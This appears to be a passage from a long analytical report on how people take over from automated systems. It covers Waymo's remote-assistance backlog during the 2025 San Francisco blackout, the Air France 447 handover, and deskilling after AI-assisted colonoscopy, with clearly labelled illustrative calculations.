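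Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The vehicle must be able to stop by itself in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. A human supervisor must also be able to approve manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle remotely. A car designed to meet only the first requirement could still have tried to pull over, as Cruise's car did, because the side of the road is usually safer than a traffic lane. A supervisor could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for approval before moving.

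## When many machines ask for human help at once

A driverless car that stops and waits for a person's approval depends on someone being free to give it. Usually someone is free within seconds. But on the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused the same problem for hundreds of Waymo's cars, and the staff could not keep up with their requests.

### How remote assistance works

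In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they organise remote assistance, in which staff advise a car but do not drive it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo's letter, published in the same file, describes a five-step sequence.

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on.
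2. The request goes to a free agent with the right certificate for that kind of task.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The software compares the advice with current conditions, then follows or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from another car.

No Waymo agent is assigned to watch a particular car. Waymo says that its agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software settles the vast majority of its questions before the answer arrives. The company plans its staffing from records of past requests by city and time of day, and from the mileage it expects. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work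 in the United States and half in the Philippines.

Companies plan differently for a shortage of staff. If an Aurora truck gets no answer for any reason, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tracks how busy its staff are and can take robotaxis out of service. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo says its cars will find a place to pull over if they lose their connection. In San Francisco, though, a car with a good connection could apparently still get no answer because all the agents were busy.

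### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that the outage began at about 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, though Waymo noticed the first dark traffic lights around noon.

Waymo had already designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid driverless rides, that this caused no notable trouble for several hours. Around 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, replies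 slowed, and some cars remained stopped at dark intersections.

Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo has since blamed the backlog of requests. That is the company's own account, but it is plausible and does not flatter the company.

The city's records show the effect on emergency crews. The times below come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), except for the two entries about Waymo's requests and service, which come from Waymo's filing.

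| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 pm | Requests for remote assistance begin to exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's emergency hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of them |
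| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about the blocked fire crew |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline is separate from remote assistance, so the blackout overwhelmed two groups of Waymo's staff at once. Meanwhile, the city's dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

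The backlog doesn't explain everything. If Waymo's timing is right, the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before requests surged. The hotline problem had also occurred before. In June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

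The city found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked a bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA says these figures are too low because staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to write reports.

### What Waymo counted

At a hearing in January, Waymo refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events" between noon and 11 pm. Some accounts have treated each event as a separate car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, uses similar wording.

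Waymo's filing counts stops rather than cars. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The 829 Waymo cars that entered the affected area during those hours averaged almost two stops each. The Voice of San Francisco reported the count correctly after asking the company.

Not all the stops were at dark signals. Waymo says some may have come from ordinary congestion or from waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It also says it can't be sure a car needed help without expert review of each stop. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three quarters of the 7,000 signals without such a stop, so the rule for dark signals worked most of the time. But with hundreds of cars in the area, long waits in a minority of cases were enough to block streets.

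In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, including at least two by first responders. Waymo's spokesman told KQED there were 64, of which the company's roadside staff or tow trucks handled 62 and first responders handled two. The city found at least four incidents in which its own crews had moved a car. These differences hardly matter, but Waymo also hasn't published how long the stops lasted, which is a more serious gap. A car that stands still for two minutes is counted the same as one that blocks a street for an hour.

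### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars ask for help, so any calculation has to use assumed rates. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour on an ordinary day, they send 50 requests a minute, and the agents are busy about a third of the time.

Now the power fails around 800 of the cars, and these begin to ask ten times an hour. The other 2,200 carry on as before. Requests arrive at a rate of

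$$\frac{800\times 10+2{,}200\times 1}{60}=170$$

a minute, so at first the backlog grows by 30 a minute.

It doesn't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer asks nothing more. Let $W$ be the average time in minutes from a request to its answer. A car in the blackout drives for six minutes on average and then waits for $W$, so it sends one request every $6+W$ minutes. A car elsewhere sends one every $60+W$ minutes. The queue stops growing when requests arrive only as fast as the agents can clear them:

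$$\frac{800}{6+W}+\frac{2{,}200}{60+W}=140.$$

The solution is $W\approx 1.7$ minutes, with about 230 cars stopped at any moment. That is a nuisance, but most of these stops would be too short to count as stoppage events.

The result changes drastically if each request takes longer, as it might when an agent has to make sense of a dark intersection full of confused drivers.

| Time per request | Requests cleared per minute | Average wait | Cars waiting in the blackout | Cars waiting elsewhere |
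|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 140 | 1.7 minutes | 170 | 60 |
| 45 seconds | 93 | 7 minutes | 440 | 240 |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 14 minutes | 560 | 410 |

Doubling the time per request makes the wait about eight times as long. The last column assumes that one pool of agents serves all cities and answers requests in order of arrival. Under those assumptions, a blackout in San Francisco would also stop hundreds of cars in places where the lights are working.

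The example leaves out two effects on the length of the queue. Waymo's software often resolves the problem while waiting for help, which shortens the queue. But a car waiting at an intersection also gets in the way of other cars, which may then send their own requests and lengthen it.

### Common causes and average demand

Seventy agents seemed like enough in this example, because they could handle nearly three times the requests of an ordinary day. If the cars request help independently, at an average of 50 requests per minute, the standard deviation is about seven ($\sqrt{50}$). A minute with 140 requests would be more than twelve standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen.

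A blackout breaks the assumption that cars will need help independently of one another. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event makes many units fail at once. The cars that stopped in San Francisco had no mechanical fault and made no unusual mistake. Each followed a cautious rule that made sense for a single car at a single broken light. The rule caused trouble because hundreds of cars followed it at the same time and one group of people had to answer them all.

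Growth can make the problem worse. Random fluctuations in demand partly cancel out in a large fleet, so it needs fewer agents per car on ordinary days. To keep a margin of four standard deviations over ordinary demand, a company with 3,000 cars would need one agent for every 77 cars, while a company with 30,000 would need one for every 102. A manager who planned for ordinary days would therefore reduce the number of agents per car as the fleet grew. But in a blackout, ten times as many cars at dark signals send ten times as many requests, so the larger fleet would have fewer agents per request.

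Hiring for the worst case is expensive. If the power failed around all 3,000 cars, they would send 500 requests a minute, and the company would need 250 agents to handle them. Only about 25 of those agents would be busy on a normal day. A company can instead call in extra people at short notice, have the cars request help less often, or take cars off the road early, as Zoox says it does. All three require the company to notice the surge quickly. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after its surge began.

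The event that makes many machines ask for help can also reduce the capacity to respond. Waymo had started sending cars back to its depots at about 3 pm because some of its own facilities had lost power. The streets that tow trucks needed were congested, and the firefighters who might have moved a stalled car were answering 58% more calls than usual.

There is little dispute that someone should have foreseen this. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that California loses power all the time and that this was no edge case. Koopman called the blackout a preview of an earthquake. Waymo's filing called it "a novel challenge", which may be a fair description of the number of cars involved but not of the dark signals.

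### Fewer questions and more information

Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly rise, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there treat dark signals as part of the outage and send fewer confirmation requests.

The second change reduces how often machines ask for help. In the queue example, if the cars in the blackout asked five times an hour instead of ten, requests would fall to 103 a minute and no lasting queue would form. If each request took a full minute, however, the average wait would fall only from 14 minutes to nine.

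Dropping the confirmation requests also removes a check. How much that matters depends on how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake. Suppose the cars request confirmation at 2,000 crossings in one evening, one in 200 of these would have been a mistake, and agents catch nine out of ten mistakes. Dropping the requests then adds nine mistakes. If only one in 20,000 would have been a mistake, it adds almost none. Waymo must have the records to estimate this but hasn't published them. It describes the confirmations as an extra precaution from its early days, and the software usually resolves its own questions, which suggests that many of the confirmations were unnecessary.

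A remote agent's confirmation can introduce errors as well as prevent them. In one case the American National Transportation Safety Board investigated, a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Waymo's change is probably right for ordinary dark intersections, but it seems riskier where police direct traffic by hand, as they did that evening, because "treat it as a four-way stop" is then the wrong rule. A Waymo car had a collision at such an intersection the following May, after it lost sight of the officer.

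Both changes are also specific to power cuts. An earthquake or flood could cause a surge of requests about blocked roads while most traffic lights still work, and an alert that counts only requests about traffic lights would not go off.

### The fleet as one system

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, suspected a problem with the queue itself a few days before Waymo mentioned one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can cause spiralling delays, worse than the staff shortage alone would cause.

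His evidence was the pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five are stuck in a row at a dark intersection and an agent first answers the request from the fifth, that car still can't move. Answering the first car may release all five, but a system that treats the cars as independent has no basis for putting the first car ahead of the others. A system that manages the fleet as a whole would first help whichever car is blocking the others or an ambulance. Waymo told the city in March that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems, though SFCTA's account of the hearing doesn't describe how it works.

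Smith also says that a car that pauses in an active traffic lane while it waits for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, because level 4 requires a fallback that needs no person. The bigger problem is that Waymo's cars had a fallback for a lost connection but could stand in the road for many minutes while waiting for an answer. If a car pulled over by itself after a set time, its fallback would not depend on staff. Aurora describes something like this for its trucks, but it would not always work in San Francisco, where a car may have no free kerb.

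### The city's criticisms and Waymo's replies

City officials questioned Waymo at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the Department of Emergency Management, complained that the city's crews had become "default roadside assistance" for the company. Waymo accepted full responsibility for the poor communication that evening. According to The Voice of San Francisco, it said it had not suspended service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. This reasonable aim doesn't explain why dispatchers waited on hold.

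Waymo said it could increase the number of agents with demand and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no figures. It also would not commit to connecting the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software. During the blackout, the city sent two such messages about the burning building, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew there.

Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, objected to relying on agents in the Philippines during an emergency, but distance had little to do with this failure. Waymo says the typical signal delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The extra tenth of a second is trivial when the wait for an agent lasts minutes.

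The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of each company's fleet, and to make the number, length and location of stops public. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. The city has the better argument on disclosure, because without the length and location of the stops, it can't tell whether a plan would have kept the ambulance moving. SFMTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) also notes that firefighters have often moved stalled cars by using the steering wheel and pedals, which some newer robotaxis don't have. Those cars would have to wait for a tow truck.

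All seven companies in the Senate inquiry also refused to say how often their staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. It also found that only Waymo uses overseas agents, that those agents need only a local driving licence, and that signal delays vary widely between companies. In the fifth finding, the office cites the school-bus case to question the companies' claim that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

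The refusal is the most important of these findings for a blackout. Waymo has disclosed how many agents and cars it has, but an outsider also needs to know how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to judge whether 70 agents are enough. The companies say these figures would help competitors, but they could give them to a regulator in confidence, along with the results of a simulated blackout.

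### California's 30-second rule

Before the blackout, California had already passed AB 1777, a law that addresses part of the problem, but its requirements had not yet taken effect. The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024), who wrote the law, says it requires a dedicated phone line for first responders and a voice link that lets people near the car speak to the company. It also lets police issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

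California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires autonomous vehicle companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and it lets local emergency officials send electronic orders that close an area to driverless cars (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The department can also restrict a permit, as it did in November 2026 when it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after the company's cars entered construction zones (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)).

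Neither the department nor the companies appear to have published answering times since July, so there is only indirect evidence of how well the companies comply. *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (KFBK News Radio, 2026) reports that in July NHTSA told robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a new state rule with penalties for blockages of more than 30 minutes. Regulators evidently still considered blocked emergency crews a problem, but that doesn't show how quickly companies answer calls, since a company could answer every call in ten seconds and still have cars in the way.

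If compliance figures are published, an annual average could hide a failure during a blackout. Suppose dispatchers call a company 3,100 times in a year and it answers 99% of the calls within 30 seconds. The other 1% is 31 calls, the same number that San Francisco's dispatchers made on 20 December. The company could take longer than 30 seconds to answer every call during an emergency like that and still report 99%. To detect this, the state would need separate figures for the busiest hours.

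Even if someone answers the phone quickly, the car stays put until a remote agent gets it to drive on or someone nearby moves it by hand, and in a blackout both may be busy. The law would be more useful if it also limited the time until the road is clear. The 30-minute threshold is a start, but 30 minutes is a very long time for an ambulance to wait.

State senator Dave Cortese has proposed limiting how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor (Senate Bill 1246, described in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*). Such a limit would fit Waymo's system badly, because its agents take requests from a common pool instead of monitoring cars. The limit would also have to be very strict to prevent a queue. In the example above, a blackout across the whole fleet would require one agent for every 12 cars, compared with one for every 120 to meet average demand on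 an ordinary day. Requiring companies to show that their fleets can clear the road when most requests go unanswered would address the danger more directly, and would let each company decide how much of the work to give to people.

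## Handing control to people who are out of practice

A person who is available to help a machine may not be ready to take over. A remote agent who answers a robotaxi's request usually hasn't been watching that car, and an airline pilot may never have flown by hand at the altitude where the autopilot switches itself off. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why such handovers go wrong. The short paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

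### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a job because they consider the human operator slow or unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they know how to specify, so the operator does the rest. This usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. By then something is probably wrong with the plant as well, so the operator needs more skill than usual but is out of practice because the system normally does the work.

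One problem is that people may not notice the failure. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until they no longer can.

Another difficulty is understanding the situation in time. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who has only been monitoring has to act without it or spend time building it.

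The third problem is that physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. A former expert who takes over may control the process like a beginner, which makes it hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy control. Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would not get that training.

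She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. For example, if a hypothetical system hands over control once in 1,000 hours, an operator who works 1,500 hours a year gets a real handover every eight months. If engineers make the system a hundred times more reliable, the average wait is 67 years, so most operators will never have a real handover.

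### The last four minutes of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

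The accident is evidence about the handover, not about gaps in training data, because engineers wrote the autopilot's rules rather than training it. The autopilot stopped when its inputs became unreliable, which is what the detectors described earlier are supposed to do.

Those inputs came from Pitot probes, small tubes on the outside of the aircraft that measure air pressure. Computers use these measurements to calculate airspeed. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

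The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier for a normal rest period, leaving two co-pilots in charge.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; one co-pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:10 | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
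| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling up |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns; the aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The icing made the speed displays wrong for about a minute at most. According to the investigators' simulation, if the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but its nose angle and altitude would have changed little.

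### What the crew noticed, understood and could do

The crew noticed the disconnection immediately and the loss of airspeed within about 11 seconds, but they apparently never recognised the stall. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, even though it was loud and the aircraft was probably shaking. The BEA suggests several reasons. A different alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. The earlier stall warnings were so short that they could have seemed false. No visual signal accompanied the warning, and busy people tend to trust their eyes over their ears.

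The cockpit made the situation hard to understand. The computers had detected inconsistent airspeed readings, but the pilots got no message about this. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, in a quickly changing order. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the remaining automatic aids and set a known nose angle and engine thrust, but neither pilot called for it. One of those aids, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, disappeared and came back several times, and at times it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

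The stall warning then became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that trigger it, so the warning went silent in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning.

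His flying also fits Bainbridge's description of someone out of practice. He moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits, and kept the aircraft rocking, partly because he was surprised and partly because the aircraft responded differently to roll commands in its new mode. He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, and neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Long-haul pilots can log many hours while mostly practising monitoring.

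The three problems made one another worse. Controlling the aircraft took up the attention the pilots needed to diagnose the fault, and without a diagnosis they couldn't tell which way to fly.

It would be easy to blame an unusually poor crew, so the investigators examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot disconnected in all of them. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude within about a thousand feet, and all of them got the autopilot back. On this record, the handover looks safe. But with no failures in 13 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as

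$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 21\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. The records also show no sign that any of the 13 crews applied the procedure. Air France, Airbus and the authorities had considered the risk under control partly because a procedure existed, and nobody had acted on the fact that pilots weren't using it. The good outcomes came from something else, probably from pilots who made small corrections and waited.

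### Takeover times and pilots' skills

The most common measurement of a handover in cars is the *takeover time*, from the car's request until the driver acts. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels about 80 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or similar device, and less time if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The average may therefore be too low for ordinary commutes, where drivers have usually not just practised a takeover.

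Some drivers also take much longer than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when nothing was urgent. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. UN Regulation 157 normally allows ten seconds before the car begins to stop, which would be more than enough time for most of these drivers but too little for the slowest.

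Takeover time measures only how quickly a person starts to respond. The co-pilot of Air France 447 announced that he had the controls almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, which would count as an excellent takeover time in a driving study, but the aircraft was stalling less than a minute later. Handover tests should therefore also measure what people do in the minute after they take over and whether they can explain what has gone wrong.

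For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on these tasks.

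This finding qualifies Bainbridge's argument, which gives physical skill as much weight as knowledge. Sixteen pilots are a small sample, and they knew they were being tested, so the results may not apply to a sudden failure at night. But the results suggest that an operator may still steer well after losing the habit of working out where to go.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss among people who use a learned system comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

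*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. According to a review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced; the researchers say in The Hospitalist that each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

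The patients weren't randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. HMP Global Learning Network reports that after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as in the earlier period. The raw numbers give 0.73, so differences in age and sex don't explain the fall. Other differences, such as the reason for the examination or the season, could still explain it.

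Workload is a more serious objection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres began using AI. Doctors who do 74% more examinations may hurry and miss more. The study had no comparison group of centres that became equally busy without AI, which would have separated the effect of workload from loss of skill.

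The statistics also deserve some caution. The published confidence interval matches one calculated by treating all 1,443 patients as independent, but only 19 doctors examined them. If the more thorough doctors did a larger share of the unassisted work in the first period, the detection rate could fall without anyone getting worse. The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance would also produce this pattern, because a centre that scores unusually well in one three-month period will tend to score closer to its normal level in the next.

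If the effect is real, it seems more likely to be a change in attention than a loss of skill, so "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. Doctors who have done thousands of examinations are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, especially since they still did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations without AI. But a doctor who gets used to a marker appearing on the screen may search less actively when there is no marker. In Bainbridge's terms, this would be a problem of noticing, and it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

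*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of medical deskilling from AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since set up a prospective trial in Norway, with measurements planned in advance, described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. It separates doctors by experience, which makes sense because the same AI could make an expert less watchful while showing a beginner what to look for. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies. Their study followed only six doctors and was also retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than the Polish one, but it is still a reason not to assume that doctors trained with AI must be worse.

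### Regular manual work

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This keeps their manual skills in use and gives them a recent picture of how the plant behaves. Casner's results suggest choosing manual work that exercises the skill that fades. For a pilot, that means turning off the map and planning the next step from the instruments. Turning off the autopilot but still following the computer's guidance bars practises the skill that lasts best.

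In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, far more manual work than most schedules would include, and their detection rate apparently fell anyway. Either the fall had another cause, such as workload, or regular manual work isn't enough by itself to keep people attentive. Attention may depend on feedback as much as on repetition, which a clinic could test by giving doctors their unassisted detection rates every month.

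Manual work has a cost too, if the machine is better. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that doctors find adenomas in 34% of patients with AI, and that their unassisted rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4% as in Poland. A clinic that uses AI for half of its patients would then find them in

$$0.5\times 34+0.5\times 22.4=28.2\%$$

of patients, slightly fewer than before it bought the system. Using AI for everyone would give 34% but leave no unassisted practice at all. Simulators are attractive because nobody is harmed by a mistake in one.

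### Simulators and surprise

All three pilots of Air France 447 had practised losing reliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. The BEA explains that the exercise did them little good because they knew what was coming, it had none of the many failure messages that appeared in the real event, and the two co-pilots had not practised the procedure at high altitude. Their stall training also lacked high-altitude practice. After basic training, they had only one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where a pilot has much more margin before the stall warning sounds.

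People can also face events outside their training, as this crew did. The investigators recommended mandatory practice in recognising stalls and recovering from them by hand, including at high altitude, and training scenarios that contain real surprises. Air France had already added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed at high altitude in the summer of 2009.

These changes are a sensible response to the accident, but recommending them doesn't show that the training works. The best test would be to simulate an unannounced failure months after the training and compare these pilots with pilots who had the older kind. As Bainbridge points out, though, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for these cases. For Air France 447, the strategy could have been simply to keep the nose angle and thrust near their normal cruising values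 until the cause was clear.

### Earlier and clearer warnings

An earlier warning should help by giving people more time to work out what is happening, but this is possible only for limits that the machine can predict. A car can warn its driver a few minutes before its approved stretch of motorway ends, but not before a lorry sheds its load. The Pitot probes also failed too quickly for an early warning, going from normal to useless within seconds. Bainbridge argues that when a failure leaves almost no time, the response must be automatic, as it is when a driverless car brings itself to a stop.

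More warnings can also make things worse, as they did in the cockpit, where the pilots had plenty of alarms but no message stating the cause. The investigators recommended that regulators consider a dedicated message for cases in which the computers have identified the fault, and a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air. They also recommended a review of the guidance bars, so that these disappear or give correct instructions during a stall. These changes would make the situation easier to understand without requiring pilots to remember more. But designers have to anticipate the fault, and a learned system in unfamiliar conditions often can't identify what is wrong.

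Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should "fail obviously" applies even when a system can't explain its difficulty. It can still make the growing difficulty visible, for example by showing how hard it is working to hold a course. She warns against adding artificial failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

### When a better machine is worth some loss of skill

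Defenders of automation can accept all of this and reply that people don't need to be good at a job that a machine does better. Few people regret that most drivers can't start a car with a crank. The reply has force, because the number of accidents depends on how often people have to take over as well as on how badly they do it. If a machine hands over once in 1,000 hours and people fail at 1% of handovers, there is one accident in 100,000 hours. Suppose engineers make it ten times more reliable and people, now out of practice, fail five times as often. The rate becomes

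$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 0.05=\frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

per hour, which is half the old one. The loss of skill has cancelled a little under half of the improvement, but passengers are still better off. (All these figures are invented.) It would cancel the improvement only if people failed ten times as often.

The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that in colonoscopy, too, randomised trials consistently find higher detection rates with AI, which is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. If the AI were missing for only 1% of patients, the drop in Poland would lower a clinic's overall detection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. How much the extra detections help patients is less certain. Many are very small growths, and no long-term study has yet shown fewer cancer deaths. The review also cites a 39% increase in the removal of a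 usually harmless kind of polyp.

This calculation assumes that the AI is either working or visibly unavailable. A system that meets unfamiliar conditions often keeps running and gives wrong answers, as the eye-disease program might with a new type of camera. The doctor's own search is then the only protection, but nobody has told the doctor to take over. If AI has made doctors less watchful, the harm would fall on patients whose examinations looked normal, and a hospital that measured unassisted performance only during breakdowns would miss it.

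The reply is also weaker where rare failures do great harm or happen at the same time. A doctor who misses an adenoma may find it at the next examination, but the crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute before the stall. When one software fault sends thousands of people back to manual work on the same day, an average over ordinary days is a poor guide to how much harm their lost skill will do.

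## Contingency plans for organisations that depend on AI

A contingency plan has to ensure that the organisation keeps enough people to take over from an AI system and decides beforehand when they should step in. Zillow, an American property website, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia each handed a task to software and then had to reverse the decision publicly. In both cases, managers had committed the organisation to plans based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong, although the software had not visibly broken down.

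### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold houses. Each offer depended on a forecast of what the house would sell for months later. The same house sells for a different price when the market moves, so the company was exposed to concept shift.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. That is roughly $31,000 per home bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average overpayment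 was around 8%.
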